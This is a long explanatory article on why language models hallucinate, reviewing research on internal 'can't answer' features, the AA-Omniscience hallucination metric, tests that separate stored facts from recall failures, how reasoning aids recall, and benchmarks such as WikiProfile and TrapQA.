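### How a familiar name can suppress "I can't answer"

The incentives explain why a model might guess, but not how it comes to answer one question and decline another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced part of this process inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, then strengthened or weakened them to see how the output changed.

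The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks the model a question. A well-known name activates other features, which suppress the default. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but responds that it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

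A model can hallucinate when it recognises a name but lacks the particular fact requested. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one on image recognition that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer, but the model had no correct title to give. A model may therefore be more likely to hallucinate about a moderately well-known person than about an unknown one, even though it has more information about the first.

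It also means that a refusal on an invented name is poor evidence of caution. A better test is to ask about real people, companies or products that are somewhat known, and request details that few sources mention. The evidence for the mechanism is good for the examples the researchers traced, because changing the features changed the answers. But they worked with one model, and their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

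*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) studies the choice between answering and abstaining in ten open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. As the strength of an intervention on the models' internal activity rose from 1 to 3, the rate of false commitments, or answers where the model should have abstained, fell in all ten. It fell from 38 to 15 percent in Qwen 4B but only from 43 to 41 percent in Gemma 4B. At a strength of 1,000, eight of the models were back near their starting rates. Changing internal activity can therefore make small models guess less, but the right strength differs from model to model, and the same adjustment may not work in much larger ones.

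### What AA-Omniscience measures

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of closed-book questions to find out how often current models guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 in October, after removing questions that had become too easy or were public, adding new ones and correcting faulty ones. The new version has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once, without tools (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

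The benchmark reports three numbers. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score runs from −100 to 100 and subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, with no penalty for declining. The hallucination rate, as defined in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is "the proportion of incorrect answers out of all non-correct responses":

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

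A hallucination rate of 60 percent means that when the model fails to give a correct answer, it gives a wrong one 60 percent of the time and otherwise declines or answers partially. Many readers will misread it as the share of all the model's answers that are false. A model that gets 99 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on the last has a hallucination rate of 100 percent.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79 percent, and the highest net score, 67. The difference implies that about 12 percent of its answers are wrong. Since 21 percent are not correct, its hallucination rate should be about 57 percent. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports similar rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy, and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol. So even the most accurate models guess wrongly more often than not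 when they lack the answer.

Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4 percent. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third with 8 percent. On the older version of the test, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* describes, a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1 percent. A low rate can mean that a model declines most questions, so the rate is useful only alongside accuracy.

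The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 79 of 100 questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 9, for a rate of 12/21, or 57 percent. If it then learns the answers to three of the questions it declined, the rate rises to 12/18, or 67 percent, although it makes no new mistakes. The share of the model's answers that are wrong is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer. That share is 12/91 before the improvement and 12/94 after it, or about 13 percent both times.

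Net scores have risen quickly. In November 2025 the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the same version. Fable 5.2 scored 67 on the newer version, where most models score lower, so easier questions don't explain the improvement. Leaked questions are also unlikely to explain it, because scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

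Google's models show how much the tendency to guess can change. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88 percent, compared with 48 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4 percent. The questions changed in between, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The drop supports the view that guessing depends heavily on how developers train a model, though it does not show whether Google changed its grading, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, or something else.

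### Evidence on recent and changing facts

AA-Omniscience groups its results by subject, not by when a fact became true, so a high score does not show that a model is up to date. It also can't show whether a model lacks a fact or failed to recall it. Google's factuality benchmark has a similar gap. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* notes that the benchmark does not test rapidly changing information and treats Wikipedia as the correct answer when testing stored knowledge.

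The better evidence comes from tests built around dates, such as LLMLagBench's news questions and ViAdminShift's questions about Vietnam. LLMLagBench found that Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge becomes sparse well before the date of its latest training data, so a single published cutoff can make a model look more current than it is. Each test covers a narrow kind of fact, and neither gives a general error rate for facts that change over time.

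Someone who relies on a model for current information can test it with facts from their own field. An accountant, for example, could collect twenty tax thresholds that changed at known dates, some before the model's training cutoff and some after, and add a few that have not changed for a decade. If the model gets the unchanged thresholds right but gives the old value for every threshold that changed after the cutoff, its knowledge is out of date. If it also gives old values for thresholds that changed well before the cutoff, it may have stored the new values but failed to recall them. If it gets the unchanged thresholds wrong too, it has a problem that a newer cutoff would not fix.

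## Checking whether a stored fact could not be recalled

When a model gives an old tax threshold that changed well before its cutoff, the error doesn't show whether the new threshold is in its parameters. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the researchers could tell. They asked the open model Qwen2.5-72B for the word that means managing a country's foreign relations alone, without consulting others. It answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. The right word was "unilateralism", which the model picked from four options whatever their order. When the researchers added that the word began with u, the model produced it in 20 of 20 attempts. It never produced the word without the letter or with a wrong letter.

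The model had evidently stored the word but could not recall it from the definition alone. Someone who gave up after 21 failures would have wrongly concluded that the word was missing. Most cases are less clear-cut, so researchers have developed more systematic tests. One rewords a question, and another compares what a model can fill in when given a familiar text with what it can answer without that text.

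### Asking the same question in other words

Kim and colleagues take a question that a model got wrong and ask it again with different wordings, instructions and sampling settings. None of the new versions may contain a hint. "How many provinces does Vietnam have?" could become "Into how many provinces is Vietnam divided?" It could not become "How many provinces has Vietnam had since the 2025 merger?", because that tells the model about the merger. The replies, including the original one, determine the label:

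- Semantic illusion: at least one reply is correct.
- Expressed uncertainty: no reply is correct, but in at least one the model says that it doesn't know or isn't sure.
- Confabulation: every reply is wrong and confident.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Many people who know the story of Noah still answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Semantic illusions and confabulations both count as hallucinations, but expressed uncertainty does not. If the question is about a single fact, a semantic illusion is a recall failure.

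To find out how many wordings the test needs, the researchers used 30 paraphrases of each question. About ten were enough for the labels to agree well with those from all 30, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For a single important fact, using more is safer. In a typical semantic illusion, Llama 3.1 8B answered only about four of the 30 paraphrases correctly (13 percent), and ten paraphrases drawn at random would miss all four about 18 percent of the time.

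Testing more paraphrases can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion, because a single correct reply is enough for that label. It can never do the reverse. The share of confabulations is therefore only an upper bound on the share of facts that the model lacks. Some of the facts behind confabulations may be in the parameters even though no wording brings them out. For example, Qwen2.5-72B produced "unilateralism" only when given the first letter, a hint this test would not allow.

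The test can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases did not accidentally make the right answer more likely, but a model could still guess it by luck. If a question has ten plausible answers and the model picks one at random each time, it has a 65 percent chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Testers should therefore use facts that are hard to guess, and repeat any wording that produced the right answer to see whether it does so again.

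### Which errors existing methods catch

Kim and colleagues used the labels to classify the errors that two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, made on closed-book trivia questions. When every instruction asked for an answer, 62 percent of the errors were semantic illusions, 36 percent were confabulations and 2 percent were expressed uncertainty. Adding an instruction that allowed "I don't know" cut confabulations to 4 percent and raised expressed uncertainty to 32 percent. A single admission of uncertainty among many replies is enough to change the label, so this increase does not mean that the models would usually decline to answer.

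The researchers then tried 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The table shows average results for the seven that rely on signs of uncertainty. "Missed" is the percentage of errors that a method did not flag, and "corrected" is the percentage of flagged errors that it turned into right answers.

| Type of error | Missed, answer required | Missed, "I don't know" allowed | Corrected, answer required | Corrected, "I don't know" allowed |
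|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 36 | 36 | 30 | 30 |
| Confabulation | 34 | 50 | 4 | 2 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 23 | 31 | 0 | 0.4 |

These methods were best at flagging expressed uncertainty, which a reader can already see in the answer. When the models could say "I don't know", the methods missed half of the remaining confabulations. Methods based on the model's internal activity detected confabulations better than methods based on doubt expressed in the answer.

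Corrections worked almost only on semantic illusions. Of the 14 methods, only those that added outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20 percent, and even they did better on semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues point out that the labels do not guarantee this result, because the methods received only the original question. The result is still partly expected, since any method that makes the model try again is more likely to correct an answer that the model sometimes gets right. Results also varied widely between methods. The 50 percent figure, for example, has a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

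This makes it worth rewording a question before adding a search tool, but researchers often skip that step. Kim and colleagues audited 91 text-model papers with "hallucination" in their titles, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Fifteen percent of the papers both concluded that models needed new knowledge and either separated hallucination from uncertainty or used uncertainty as a sign of it. Most of these had not tested whether the errors persisted when the question was reworded.

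The papers also measured different things. About 35 percent defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40 percent as any factual error, 21 percent as a departure from a source and 4 percent as an inconsistency within a response. In a survey of 24 first authors, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did. Hallucination rates from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

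### Comparing storage with recall

Rephrasing reveals a stored fact only if one of the wordings happens to work. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, test storage more directly by recreating the text in which the model probably met the fact. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The questions about it work as follows:

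1. Two storage questions include the opening of the Wikipedia article, up to the point where Paterson's name appears. In one, the model has to continue the text. In the other, it has to answer a question about the bassist.

2. Four recall questions leave out the article. Two ask for the bassist in different words. The other two are reverse questions, which name Paterson and ask for the band.

3. Four multiple-choice questions test whether the model recognises the answers to the recall questions.

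The model answers each question eight times and passes if more than half of its clearly right or wrong answers are right. A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of the two storage questions, and as known if it passes all four recall questions. The model answers the storage questions with reasoning switched off, so that it has less chance to work out the answer. It answers the recall questions both with and without reasoning.

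This gives five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each for five of the 13 models.

| Model | Stored, recalled directly | Stored, recalled only with reasoning | Stored, not recalled | Neither stored nor known | Not stored, known with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
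| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

The strongest models stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 26 to 34 percent (the paper's introduction gives 25 to 33 percent). In models trained to reason, switching reasoning on recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with less than 20 percent of those they had not stored.

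Larger Gemma 3 models stored far more facts but could not recall many of the extra ones. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of facts neither stored nor known fell from 85 to 23 percent, while the share stored but not recalled rose from 13 to 32 percent.

Recall was also the main difficulty with obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6 percent of the stored facts from the most visited pages but only 63.3 percent of those from the least visited. So when a strong model gets an obscure encyclopedia fact wrong, it has probably stored the fact.

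### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two storage questions, but as known only if it passes all four recall questions. This difference alone can produce a large gap between the shares of facts counted as stored and as known. Suppose a model has an independent 80 percent chance of passing each question. It would count as storing 96 percent of the facts (1 − 0.2²) but knowing only 41 percent (0.8⁴).

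Real results are not independent, so the actual distortion is smaller. The results for GPT-5 give a better idea of its size. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled about 65 percent of its stored facts under the four-question rule and 82.9 percent on the two direct questions alone. Leaving out the reverse questions cuts the shortfall in the main figures by about half, from about 35 percent to 17 percent, which is still substantial.

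The storage figures may also be too high, because a model might use clues in the opening of an article to guess a fact it hasn't stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude answers that a model could guess. Gemma 3 1B stored only 14 percent of the facts, so a weak model can rarely guess the answer from the opening. A stronger model may be better at guessing. Testing it on openings of articles about events after its training cutoff, whose facts it could not have stored, would show how much better.

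The benchmark takes its facts from Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to include in training, and leaves out facts that change over time. The storage rate of 95 to 98 percent therefore can't be applied to tax thresholds, prices or a company's internal rules.

The researchers also found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests, but they compared only two styles of wording, one close to the article and one more natural, and looked at overall performance. Their result doesn't necessarily contradict the rephrasing test, because overall performance stays the same if a new wording helps the model recall some facts but makes it miss just as many others. Kim and colleagues followed each question separately through up to 30 wordings. A tester should do the same to detect changes in individual answers.

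### The reversal curse

The reverse questions in WikiProfile test a known weakness. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes how they trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When a prompt started with the description, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. Because the celebrities were invented, the models could not have learned the reverse order from other texts.

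A fair test needs a reverse question that the original fact can answer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping A and B in "A is B" does not always produce one. "Jon Fosse is a novelist" is not enough to identify "the novelist." Many films premiere at a single festival, so Calderon and colleagues add the director's name when they ask which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival.

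Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its stored facts on direct questions and 74 percent on reverse ones. But when the questions were multiple-choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and they were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the link in both directions and only fail to recall it in one.

The multiple-choice result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a model can pass by knowing only one direction. If "Love and Money" is among the options, the model only has to recall that band's bassist and compare the name with the one in the question. Other work suggests that models store the two directions separately. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that training on the forward direction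 alone leaves the parameters needed for the reverse at zero. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that the two directions appear to be stored as separate entries even with training methods that reduce the curse.

A model may fail a reverse question because it never stored the fact in that direction. Developers would need different training data to fix this, but someone checking one wrong answer can ask from the other end whatever the cause. If a model can't name the band that Paterson formed, the person can ask who the bassist of Love and Money was. A correct answer shows that the model has the fact in a usable form.

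Reasoning cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2, possibly by letting the model list candidate bands and check each one.

### Hints, recognition and the model's own opinion

A tester who already knows the right answer can also reveal part of it to the model. Xia and colleagues asked six open models to produce the words that matched 1,503 English definitions and 903 harder Chinese ones. The models failed to produce 15 to 29 percent of the English words in 21 attempts. Where a multiple-choice test on these missed words gave a clear result, the models recognised about 11 words for every one they did not.

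Recognition alone is weak evidence that a model has stored a word, because the model can simply choose the option that best fits the definition. When the researchers replaced the right word with a plausible wrong one, the models chose it 28 to 41 percent of the time. Giving the model the word's first letter is a better test, because the model still has to produce the word. In English, the correct letter raised the success rate by 50 percentage points compared with another 20 attempts without it, while a wrong letter lowered the rate. But the first letter also reduces the number of possible words, and the researchers could not completely separate that effect from recall.

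The same approach works with facts. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer to questions whose answers had at least two tokens. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, whereas a random token lowered accuracy. The hint corrected about two-thirds of errors when the right token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but less than a third when it had ranked below the top thousand. A single letter is a safer hint, because a token can be a whole word and may reveal a large part of a short answer.

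Asking the model whether it knows the answer is much less useful. In tests by Xia and colleagues, the models' reports did not distinguish words they could recognise from words they could not. After the researchers rejected the answer "isolationism", Qwen2.5-72B replied that it did not know the word they wanted.

### Why reasoning helps a model recall

A question such as who wrote a certain book requires no working out, so it is unclear why intermediate steps should help a model answer it. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied this with three models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. They asked 1,000 questions from each of two closed-book tests, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, and collected 100 answers per question in each mode.

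Reasoning increased pass@k, the share of questions a model got right at least once in k attempts, on both tests for all three models. When k was large, reasoning nearly doubled this share in some cases. Complex questions did not benefit more than simple ones, although there were too few complex questions for a precise comparison. This suggests that reasoning helped mainly by improving recall rather than by breaking questions into parts.

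One reason is that the network runs for every token in the context, so a longer text before the answer gives it more computation to draw on. To separate this effect from that of the trace's content, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised accuracy on a single try by 5.6 percentage points on SimpleQA-Verified, to 26.2 percent, and by 9.7 points on EntityQuestions, to 55.4 percent. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so switching to reasoning mode does not explain the whole gain.

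On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved with up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and declined with more. No amount of filler fully matched real reasoning traces, so the content of the traces must also help.

Gekhman and colleagues attribute this second effect to priming, in which related facts make the right answer easier to recall. They extracted the facts from each trace and removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They then switched reasoning off and supplied the remaining facts with the question. This recovered most of the gain from reasoning and worked considerably better than meaningless text of the same length.

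For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash could not name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. With reasoning on, it listed the kings and correctly answered Birendra. When the researchers gave it the list without the statement that Birendra was the tenth, it answered correctly with reasoning off. When they gave it filler text instead, it named the seventh king. This question requires some counting as well as recall, but most of the questions in the two tests do not depend on an ordered list.

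Training also affects how much reasoning helps a model. In the WikiProfile tests, models trained to reason answered more consistently when they did so. Prompting the larger Gemma 3 models to think step by step made them more likely to be right at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to be right nearly every time.

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the open model GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions, with a reward based on the final answer. Its score on held-out questions from the same set rose from 60 to 70 percent. Its score also rose from 31 to 35 percent on Natural Questions, a set it had not trained on, so it had not simply memorized the answers. Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in the reasoning traces, though the trained model sometimes reached the right answer sooner.

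### Invented facts in the trace

Priming carries a risk, because the model produces the related facts itself and some of them may be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in 100 Gemini 2.5 Flash traces per question by giving each fact to a model with web search. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was wrong. They excluded traces that had no facts or had any the checker could not confirm or refute.

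| Test | Correct final answers, clean traces | Correct final answers, hallucinated traces |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

These figures don't show that invented facts cause wrong answers. Hard questions may cause both, because a model that has stored little information about a subject is likely to get the related facts wrong as well as the answer.

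The researchers therefore compared hallucinated and clean traces for the same question, using only questions with at least ten of each. For each question, they plotted the share of hallucinated traces that gave a correct answer against the same share for clean traces, then fitted a line. If invented facts had no effect on accuracy, the slope should be about 1. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, which the researchers take as evidence of an effect. But random noise also flattens such a line, and shares based on as few as ten traces are noisy, so some of the apparent effect may come from the method.

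Comparing traces for the same question rules out differences in difficulty, but other explanations remain. A random early mistake, such as confusing two people with the same name, could produce both the false fact and the wrong answer. The checker also counted a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it, so it may have mislabeled some obscure but true facts. The researchers checked only 20 labels by hand. All were right, but this is compatible with an error rate of up to 14 percent.

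They also estimated how accurate a system would be if it answered only from traces whose facts were all correct. Accuracy would rise from 27.9 to 31.3 percent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9 to 59.8 percent on EntityQuestions. These gains are much smaller than the differences in the table, and they too are based on an association. A direct test would be to insert a false fact into a clean trace, leave everything else unchanged, and measure how often the final answer becomes wrong.

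## Checking whether known facts were misused

A model can recall a fact when asked and still give an answer that contradicts it. For example, small models sometimes answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with one to two billion parameters on 20 questions that each join two facts. Together, the models answered 119 of 120 questions about the separate facts correctly, but each answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions correctly.

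A language model can get both parts of a question right but the combination wrong. Press and colleagues documented this weakness in GPT-3 in 2022. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the share of such questions as the "compositionality gap" and finds that newer models have it too.

### Asking for each fact alone

Suppose a model wrongly answers yes to the earlier question of whether the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature is older than Haruki Murakami. The check goes as follows:

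1. Ask the original question several times, each time in a new conversation, to confirm that the model usually gets it wrong.

2. List every fact the answer depends on, including any that the question leaves unstated. Here they are the winner's name and the two birth years.

3. Ask for each fact alone in a fresh conversation. If the wrong answer is still in the context, it can influence the reply. Use questions that require a name or a date, because a model can guess a yes or no.

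4. In another fresh conversation, state all the facts and ask the original question again, without any hint about how to combine them.

| Facts asked alone | Whole question with facts supplied | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| All right | Right | Misused knowledge |
| All right | Still wrong | Invalid step |
| At least one wrong | Right | Missing fact or recall failure |
| At least one wrong | Still wrong | A problem with a fact and an invalid step |

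If a model answers a probe question incorrectly, rewording the question can show whether it has stored the fact. When the model answers every probe correctly and supplying the facts corrects its original answer, the best explanation is that it misused facts it knew. Another possibility is that the model occasionally makes invalid reasoning steps, and supplying the facts left it fewer steps to get wrong. The reasoning trace, if there is one, may show whether the model misused a fact or made an invalid step.

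A model that still fails with all the facts in the prompt has a different problem. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 165 questions about invented families, places and numbers, along with every fact it needed. The model answered every part of 36 questions correctly, but got the full question wrong in most of those cases. The paper gives a failure rate of 88.9 percent for these questions, though its results by question type add up to 28 failures out of 36, or 78 percent. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) also reports that some systems answered scientific questions wrongly after retrieving all the evidence they needed.

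### How often a probe must succeed

A model that states a fact correctly once may not do so reliably, so Yu, Xing and colleagues count a fact as known only if the model gets it right in several wordings and also answers the matching part of the main question. In 15 to 44 percent of the cases where the model answered that part correctly, it failed the test of several wordings. A tester who asked for each fact only once would have blamed these errors on how the model combined facts rather than on its unstable recall.

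Many failures remained under the stricter test. On questions about which of two events came first, where the model knew both dates, DeepHermes-3 failed 47 percent of the time, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 12 percent of the time, and Qwen3-8B never failed. The three models knew roughly the same number of dates, so the difference lay in how they used them. However, these percentages come from only about 20 questions per model. A review of 251 failures across the whole benchmark also attributed 28 percent to scoring or formatting.

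Qwen3-8B also failed often when it had four or more events to compare. Switching on its reasoning mode corrected 23 of 32 such failures, so in most of these cases the model could combine the facts if it wrote them out first.

### TrapQA's pairs of scientists

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) applied probe questions to larger commercial models. Their benchmark, TrapQA, has 2,925 questions that each require a choice between two similar scientists. To build it, they took the Wikipedia profiles of 9,090 scientists, removed the names and kept the most similar 0.01 percent of pairs. For each pair, Google's Gemini then wrote a description that fits both scientists, plus one fact that rules out one of them.

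One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture, became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society and never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. Einstein won the prize, so the answer is Witten. The two probe questions, each in its own conversation, are whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did.

The researchers tested four models, each at a low and a high reasoning setting, without search or other tools. The table shows the percentage of wrong choices.

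| Model | Names only, low | Names only, high | Profiles supplied, low | Profiles supplied, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5 | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8 | 10.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 6.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 3.4 | 0 |

Supplying both scientists' profiles removed nearly all the errors, so the models could make the comparison when given the facts. Gemini's lead deserves some caution because Gemini also wrote the questions. GPT-5.2 also gave wrong answers to 11 percent of 1,500 similar questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, so the weakness extends beyond questions about scientists.

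Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the low setting made 699 errors. The probe results divide its answers as follows:

| Probes right | Wrong choices | Right choices | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 424 | 1,809 | 19% |
| One | 266 | 401 | 40% |
| Neither | 9 | 16 | 36% |

In 61 percent of the errors, Claude answered both probes correctly and then chose the wrong person, so missing facts can't be the whole explanation. Knowing the facts helped, since the error rate was half as high when both probes were right.

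### How many right probes were lucky

The yes-or-no probes are a weak test of knowledge because a model that doesn't know the answer can still guess right half the time. If Claude guesses at random whenever it doesn't know a fact, it will get both probes wrong in a quarter of the cases where it knows neither fact. The nine errors with both probes wrong would then imply about 36 errors where Claude knew neither fact, and in about 18 of those it would have gotten exactly one probe right by luck.

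That leaves 248 of the 266 errors in which Claude got only one probe right. In these, Claude would have known one fact and guessed the other incorrectly. It would have guessed correctly just as often, so the 424 errors with both probes right would include another 248 in which it knew only one fact, along with nine in which it guessed both correctly. Subtracting these leaves 167 errors in which Claude knew both facts, or 24 percent of the total instead of 61 percent.

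This figure is cautious because models don't guess "yes" and "no" equally often. When Claude got exactly one probe right, it had answered "no" to both 73 percent of the time. A model that always says "no" when unsure can't get both probes right by luck, because the correct answer to exactly one of them is "yes". Knowing the "yes" fact is also enough to answer the question, since only one candidate fits the description. The coin-toss calculation gives an impossible negative number for Claude at the high setting. For Gemini at the low setting, it still leaves 41 of 73 errors, or 56 percent, with both facts known.

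The evidence therefore supports only the weaker claim that some errors come from misusing known facts. The exact share depends heavily on the probes. A tester could get a firmer figure by repeatedly asking an open question, such as which major prizes Witten has won.

### Whether to walk to the car wash

The second part of TrapQA has 500 everyday questions with two options each. In one, a payroll office scans receipts, a toll agency requires the original receipt for a refund, and the user asks what to give payroll. The sensible answer is a copy, but one model chose the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 3.6 percent of these questions wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2 percent and DeepSeek's chat model 36.4 percent.

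The best-known question of this kind comes from a social media post in February 2026. The writer wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the writer put the question to Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up test in which only five of 53 models answered correctly every time.

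The everyday questions in TrapQA have no probes to confirm that models know the relevant facts, though it seems obvious that they know a car wash needs a car. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran such a check on their own benchmark of 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined to go along with it 55 percent of the time. Because the researchers picked questions that made models fail, the scores reveal little about everyday use.

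The researchers then removed the original request and asked four of the models about the underlying fact alone. Each model got it right in more than 90 percent of cases. However, the researchers checked only the cases where the model had noticed the problem and gone along with the request anyway. For Claude Opus 4.6, these made up 13 percent of all replies, while in another 41 percent the model never mentioned the problem. The models probably knew the fact in many of those cases too, but the researchers didn't test them.

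### A frequent association against a stated constraint

Hu, Tong and colleagues explain both kinds of error as a contest between two paths from the question to an answer. Each path leads from a cue (a "key") to a piece of knowledge or a rule (a "task"). In the car-wash question, "50 metres" leads to the rule that people walk short distances, while "car wash" leads to the requirement that the car be there. The first path is far more common in ordinary text, so the model follows it. A model can also pick the right cue but retrieve the wrong relation. For instance, a description of someone who did *not* formulate special relativity may still lead the model to Einstein, because text about relativity often mentions him.

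Their main theorem compares the probabilities of the two answers:

P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≳ [π(k<sub>s</sub>, t<sub>s</sub>) / π(k<sub>c</sub>, t<sub>c</sub>)] × [P(shortcut answer | k<sub>s</sub>, t<sub>s</sub>) / P(correct answer | k<sub>c</sub>, t<sub>c</sub>)]

Here k is a key, t is a task, and the subscripts s and c mark the shortcut and the correct path. The function π measures how often a key and task occur together in the training text. The first bracket compares how frequent the two paths are, and the second compares how strongly each path leads to its own answer. If the walking path is 20 times as frequent and both paths are equally decisive, the model will choose walking by 20 to 1, or about 95 percent of the time.

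The theorem rests on strong assumptions. Normally, the wording of a question should shift the odds between two explanations toward the one that fits it better. The researchers assume that, once the two candidates are under consideration, the rest of the prompt does not change the odds between them. Under this assumption, the constraint has no influence, so the more frequent path wins. The researchers present this as a simplified case that should apply when the training text rarely mentions the two cues together.

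They also give a weaker version, in which the prompt can strengthen or weaken each path by up to a factor of B. The shortcut is then certain to be more probable only if it is more than B² times as frequent. A 20 to 1 advantage would be enough if B were below about 4.5, but a prompt with more influence could overturn it.

### Whether frequency explains the errors

The TrapQA results show that prompts matter, since even the weakest model chose the right scientist 63 percent of the time. The researchers also checked whether models simply prefer famous names, measuring fame by Wikipedia page views, page length and links. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61 percent of the questions, but all eight model settings made fewer errors on those questions. Claude's error rate at the low setting was 17 percent when the wrong candidate was more famous and 34 percent otherwise.

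Hu, Tong and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must come from particular associations, such as that between a person and an award, and not from fame in general. That is possible, but without access to the models' training data, they could not measure those associations. A simpler possible explanation is that models recall facts about famous people more easily, so they can more easily rule out a famous candidate. Consistent with this, when a model got only one probe right, it made more errors if it had missed the fact that rules out the wrong candidate than if it had missed the fact about the right one.

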